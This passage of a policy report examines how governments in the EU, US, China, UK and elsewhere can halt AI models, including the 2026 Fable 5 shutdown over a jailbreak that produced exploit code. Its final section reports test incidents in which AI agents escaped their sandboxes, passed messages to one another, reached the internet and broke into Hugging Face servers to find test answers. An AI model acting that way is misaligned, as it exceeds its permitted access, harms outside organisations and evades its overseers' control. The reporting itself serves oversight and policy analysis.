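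Although the Act uses the word "request", *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

A fine may not be enough to make a company withdraw its main product. The largest fine, three percent of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. If the company earns half its revenue from one model, that is about 22 days of the model's sales, or fewer if the company has grown since the previous year. A company facing a long withdrawal might prefer to pay, though it could be fined again if it kept refusing to withdraw the model.

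Fines also take time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies can also challenge a withdrawal decision in the EU courts, but the decision normally stays in force during the case. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which usually include a chance to be heard before the decision unless the matter is too urgent.

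The implementing regulation also contains a faster procedure, in force since 10 August, that lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The conditions are similar to those behind the TikTok Lite threat, but the risk can be to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The regulation sets no limit on how long an order may last.

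Interim measures would not work against every dangerous model. Suppose a developer carries out all the risk assessments the Act requires but misses a danger, which users then discover. If the developer does not appear to have broken the law, the Commission has to rely on Article 93 instead. A company could also argue that the Commission had no right to give itself the power to impose interim measures. The Act authorises it to settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that lead to fines, and an order to keep a model off the market arguably goes beyond that.

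### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major case under these powers is about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In October 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

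Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, or possibly January. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information", the first formal step, and is assessing the replies more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It has not fined either company.

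The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thinks this happened with Hugging Face. KultureGeek gives another argument that the Act applies, which is that it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

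If the official is right, the Commission can punish a company after a model escapes from a test but cannot stop the test beforehand. Officials would still have little control over internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper consider a major gap in AI regulation.

### A voluntary review in the United States

The United States has no law that gives an agency general power over AI models. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) instead directed several agencies to design a voluntary review.

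Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days, although law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as a review before public release.

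The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for AI models. A developer can decline the review without breaking any rule. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The agencies finished the framework around the start of August but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies for the records. On 30 October the government listed 30 documents, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, and withheld all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

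The White House argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information. Its spokesperson added that even if the tests are unclassified, that does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

Publishing the tests could help developers train models to pass them or show attackers what to try. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, have long been public, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. Companies could therefore work out whether the rules applied to them.

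CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review only because Altman mentioned it.

### How export controls can reach a hosted model

The government has a much stronger tool in export-control law. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology require an export licence. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and the company can't make those exports unless the department grants a licence.

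These letters are normally confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter covering any foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

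The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Suppose an American company shows controlled designs for a chip-making machine to an Indian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa. The law treats this as an export to India, even though nothing has left the country, because the company has released the technology to a foreign national.

Commerce applied this idea to the use of an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that when Fable 5 answers an engineer's question, it is hard to call that a release of the model's technology, since the engineer never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

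Commerce had also concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

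The government has two plausible replies. The first is that repeated access to a model might transfer some of the technology, because a foreign developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the US is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct some of its source code.

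Second, a model's answers might be controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks these rules could arguably cover some of a model's output. That reading would justify blocking working attack code more easily than blocking help with a spreadsheet. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

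The letter's stated legal grounds also fit poorly. One was a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country, so a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 to draft emails would have needed to be covered by a licence.

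Export controls on a model's weights would have a stronger legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But users of a closed model never receive the weights, so the controls would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the model. Export controls are even weaker against open-weight models, because the rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

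An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 eight days later, so the government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Challenges are difficult anyway, because the export-control statute exempts Commerce from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. Even if a company eventually won, its model might have been unavailable during the weeks when it was worth the most.

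### Is this a licensing system?

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release it to everyone. The administration approved a broad release around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

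In the article, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, so companies now wait for permission that no law requires. Several analysts with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a de facto preapproval regime. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

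The government says that the framework is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to an emergency. A senior official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

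The government is right about the law. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A developer can therefore refuse a review and release its model anyway.

But a developer that refuses knows Commerce can stop its model within hours. The letter that ended the controls on Anthropic also recorded the company's promise to coordinate with the government on future models, which looks much like a licence condition. So "licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to the leading American developers in the summer of 2026.

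It is harder to tell how far the system extends. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A company that wants to comply may not know how, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors equally. The Brennan Center (2026) thinks the "chaotic" ban may preview how the administration will regulate AI.

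### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires transparency but gives nobody the power to halt a model. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

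SB 53 can still support a halt indirectly. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a company has promised in its framework to stop deployment when a model reaches a certain level of danger, breaking that promise can be illegal. But the company writes the promise and can later change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

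New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban, which was the closest either state came to a power to keep a model off the market.

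### China and the United Kingdom

China has the clearest system of pre-release approval. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require influential AI services offered to the public in mainland China to undergo a security assessment and register. In practice, a provincial office examines each application first, then passes it to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

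The provider tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Under the national standard, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks on the standard's list are about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model that is good at finding flaws in hospital networks could therefore pass.

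The regulator can also order a provider to correct a violation after release, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes the result as a veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may output. It worries that reviews in Washington could develop the same way.

But the measures do not apply to models that a developer uses only internally, and they cover public services more clearly than the release of model weights. China's control over the dangers that concern Amodei is therefore much less obvious than its strong control over what chatbots tell its citizens.

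The United Kingdom has no equivalent of either system. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only because developers agree to provide them. No statute requires a developer to notify the government about a new frontier model, gives the institute a right of access, or lets a minister order a model withdrawn because it is dangerous.

British regulators can restrict some uses of AI under other laws. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and the medicines regulator can remove an unsafe medical device from the market. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. None of these powers clearly covers a model whose only fault is that it helps people attack computer networks. The institute could do little except warn people if it found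 such a fault and the developer released the model anyway.

### The powers compared

| Authority | Trigger | Before or after release | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Mainly after | No deadline, probably months | EU courts |
| European Commission, interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Either | Potentially days | EU courts |
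| US agencies, voluntary framework | The developer agrees to a review | Before | Up to 30 days | No binding decision to appeal |
| US Commerce Department, is-informed letter | An export threatens national security | Either | Hours | Limited court review |
| California, SB 53 | No power to halt, only fines for broken duties | Mainly after | Incident reports due in 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State courts |
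| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No power to halt, only fines for broken duties | Mainly after | Incident reports due in 72 hours | State courts |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | A public service could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before, with suspension possible after | Often months for approval | Administrative review or courts, in principle |
| United Kingdom | No general power to halt a model | Voluntary tests before release | None set | Not applicable |

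## What happened when governments stopped an AI model?

The US Commerce Department used its export powers to shut down a leading AI model in June 2026. Access ended about a day after Amazon's warning, and the public waited another 19 days to get the model back. Other governments have suspended chatbots over privacy or sexualised images, usually in one country at a time.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

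On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

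Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5. The letter barred only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and used export controls to do so. This seems likely, since officials had asked Anthropic earlier that day to take the model down altogether.

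### Two accounts of 12 June

Both sides agree that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and that Amodei did not commit to withdrawing it, but they disagree about how much chance he had to respond.

According to the government, officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Sacks wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a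 consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be treated as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic describes a much shorter exchange. According to The AI Daily Brief, the company says the government first asked to speak to Amodei around noon. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details either. On the calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

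Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as asking. An official may see a 90-minute deadline as a last request for cooperation, while the company sees it as an ultimatum. Even on the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day to examine another company's research. But Anthropic could have suspended a three-day-old model for a weekend while it looked at the evidence, and its customers could have used older models.

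The government's exact concern is also unclear. Sacks said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's national security systems were better protected. Semafor reported a third reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor could not say what evidence the government had for this, and that Anthropic says nobody raised it in their conversations. These reasons call for different remedies, since a patch would deal with the jailbreak but would not protect the government's own computers any sooner.

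### Was the danger particular to these models?

Anthropic later tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. It had 76 signatures by Monday morning, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and eventually more than 100. The signers accepted that Mythos-class models are good at turning flaws into attacks, but didn't accept that they are uniquely good at it. They also pointed out that a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code. They said the order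 had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

Stamos did distinguish between the two Anthropic models, telling Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Mythos could turn a demonstration into a fully automated attack and that Fable 5 could not. He said Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

The government's best reply is that the safeguards' failure matters more than the output in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none exceeded Mythos's level.

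Anthropic answers that a minor jailbreak may unlock some harmless requests without unlocking any dangerous ones, and it puts Amazon's jailbreak in this category. It set Fable 5's classifiers, the AI systems that screen each request, to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless.

Other testers' results were mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Its team got malicious answers within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model through several steps of malicious activity. But Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both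 the original and later safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

So Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon found, although Anthropic ran the tests on other models itself. It is less clear how far a determined attacker could have got with more time. The NSA's review might help answer this, but the government disclosed no specific threat when it acted. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

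### How the controls came off

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He said the law did not require one for an is-informed letter, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied the decision was "based on a phone call". He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was CAISI's job. If so, the evaluation was quick, because Commerce sent the letter less than a day after Amazon's first call.

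Responsibility within the government was also unclear. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing, and that the dispute deepened a conflict between him and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Its co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei stayed out of the talks, which reportedly made them easier. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. The more dangerous model came back first, presumably because the government could control who used it. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

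Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

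Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic still considered the technique minor.

The more important result may be a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
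- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first, according to Anthropic's tests. In June the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious, so they had to argue about it over the phone against a deadline.

The shutdown affected people far from the dispute, although probably few customers depended on a three-day-old model. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a reason to depend less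 on American AI. The order also shut out foreign safety institutes, which Chatham House thinks weakens the evidence allies would need in a shared crisis.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it initially offered them only to about 20 approved organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed the organisations and officials responded. The administration reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before attackers got the models.

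OpenAI had not found Sol critically dangerous under its own safety policy. In tests on the software behind two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gives this as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. It also objects to government access processes of this kind becoming the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

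The restriction also covered the cheaper models. OpenAI describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, so it is unclear what delaying Terra achieved. But all three models showed strong gains on a test of cyber skills, which may be why they were all restricted.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

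That denial became harder to accept about a week later, when Kessler said at the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the president's executive order.

Delaying the release of GPT-5.6 was much less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, and some of the safety testing would have continued during those two weeks anyway.

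### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy had used privacy law to suspend a chatbot three years earlier. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI did not tell people what data it collected and had no legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models, according to VareseNews (2023). It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages.

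The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. According to IRIS Merlin, OpenAI then blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the authority set out what the company had to do. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* gives 30 April as the deadline for the main changes.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the suspension. OpenAI had published clearer information about how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to training on their data. It also asked new users in Italy for their date of birth, and existing ones to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. A child could easily lie about their age, but the authority accepted the check as a first step.

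In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how the suspension affected programmers. They collected hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output rose from 10 to 12 elsewhere but fell from 10 to 6 in Italy. If Italian output would have risen to 12 without the ban, as it did elsewhere, then the ban halved it.

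Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, and then recovered. They also compared Italy with an artificial "Italy without a ban", built from other countries' data. They found that the ban significantly increased Google searches for tools to get round the block and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They conclude that people quickly found ways round the ban but lost working time doing so.

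This is good evidence that people can get around a national block, but weaker evidence that losing ChatGPT halves programmers' productivity, because a two-day drop may mostly reflect confusion. A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

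The authority ended its investigation in late 2024 by fining OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training data, one of the main questions behind the 2023 suspension.

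### Blocks on DeepSeek and Grok

The Italian authority acted again in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

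South Korea's privacy regulator got further by negotiating. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app from 15 February, though existing users could keep using it and the website still worked. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Other governments, including Australia and Taiwan, banned DeepSeek only from official devices. None of these measures affected copies of R1 that people ran themselves, since its weights were public. This hardly matters for privacy, because a private copy sends no data to DeepSeek, but it would matter a great deal if the concern were cyberattacks.

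Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into X, on 10 January 2026 because users were getting it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Malaysia did the same a day later, followed by the Philippines. X had already limited some image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

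The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, with conditions. The blocks probably helped push X to change Grok, but British and European regulators were putting pressure on the company at the same time, so it is hard to know how much. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the changes could still get it to make sexualised images of people, even when they told it that those people did not consent.

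### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed | Public evidence | Collateral cost | Ways round it | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | About a day to halt, 19 days to restore Fable 5 | Little from the government | Every user worldwide | Other models | A new classifier, promises about future models |
| GPT-5.6, US | Limited from the start, for 13 days | Little from the government | A delay for new users | Older or rival models | A precedent for government testing |
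| ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days from the data leak, then about 4 weeks | A published order with grounds | Users in Italy | VPNs and Tor | Privacy notices, a right to object, weak age checks |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Under 4 weeks from R1's release, then about 10 weeks | The regulator's findings, published later | New users in South Korea | Website, existing apps, downloaded weights | A revised privacy policy |
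| Grok, Indonesia | Within weeks, then about 3 weeks | Images posted in public | All users of Grok in Indonesia | VPNs | Partial limits on editing images of people |

Governments can evidently halt a hosted model quickly when they have a legal basis and the company is willing to comply, but acting quickly on good evidence is harder. Commerce acted fastest and showed the public the least, while the Italian authority took ten days and published its reasons. Published reasons give a company something definite to fix. OpenAI had a list of demands and a deadline, whereas Anthropic spent two weeks in private talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish which steps had satisfied the government when it allowed Mythos 5 back.

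The collateral harm depended mostly on how closely the measure matched the complaint. Indonesia objected to one feature but could only block the whole chatbot. X could restrict the feature itself, which would have been the better remedy if it had worked properly. Commerce's order was the worst match because it was aimed at foreigners but also took the model away from Americans.

None of these cases shows how much harm a halt prevented. Kreitmeir and Raschky could measure lost output because programmers leave an hourly record of their work, but prevented attacks leave no such record. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the shutdown prevented almost nothing, but if officials were right that attackers were close to gaining access to Mythos's full abilities, 19 days and a better classifier might have prevented a great deal. Even if no attacks occurred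 during the shutdown, that would not show who was right.

Anthropic could have answered part of the question. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so in June it could have searched the first three days of use for anyone outside Amazon who had tried the same technique, and counted how many seemed to be preparing an attack. Its account of the shutdown does not include such a count.

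## Does stopping a release stop the danger?

The halts described so far kept customers or the public from using a model. But in July 2026, a model that no customer had used broke into another company's computers.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found flaws in a shared software service and used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

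The agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) notes that they were not trying to harm Hugging Face. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what the agents were doing. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the agents soon reached the internet again. Its monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

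A ban on public release would have prevented none of this, because the main model was unreleased. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, to the general public on 9 July, just before the break-in, but it could have run the same tests even if the government had blocked that release. The public version was also probably safer than the tested one. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT can make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during this test.

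Anthropic reported similar incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In three of them, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In each case the model's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model that this was a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing company had connected it to the internet through a configuration mistake. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

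Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, so any one test is very unlikely to go wrong in this way. But developers run so many tests that some will.

Government testers had trouble as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

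These incidents complicate the case for pre-release approval. Testers usually turn off a model's cyber safeguards to find out what it can do, so requiring more testing will also create more of the situations in which these models escaped. That is a reason to require secure test environments, but probably not to test less, since the same abilities would then be discovered after release.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

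The AI Act exempts testing, but only until a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption may block the European Commission's planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), said that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

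The Commission thinks the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, and it compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's first requests to developers covered whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

A model's first use inside the company may matter more than its public release. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system in the EU. On this reading, the exemption for testing ends when internal deployment begins. A separate exemption covers AI developed solely for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that it is narrow and excludes research meant to improve a company's products. The Act contains no clear statement that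 it covers internal deployment, so Pistillo regards the question as open.

On this reading, the Act would cover the research model that attacked Hugging Face if, for example, OpenAI had already given it to staff in a European office. GPT-5.6 Sol might be an easier case for the Commission, because if its 9 July release included the EU, the tests it took part in over the following days came after release. However, the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August, which gives both companies another possible defence.

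Other laws may apply whether or not a model is on the market. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Even if the nonprofit wins, the case would deal with a past break-in and would not give any official the power to stop the next test.

### A blocked model can stay in use

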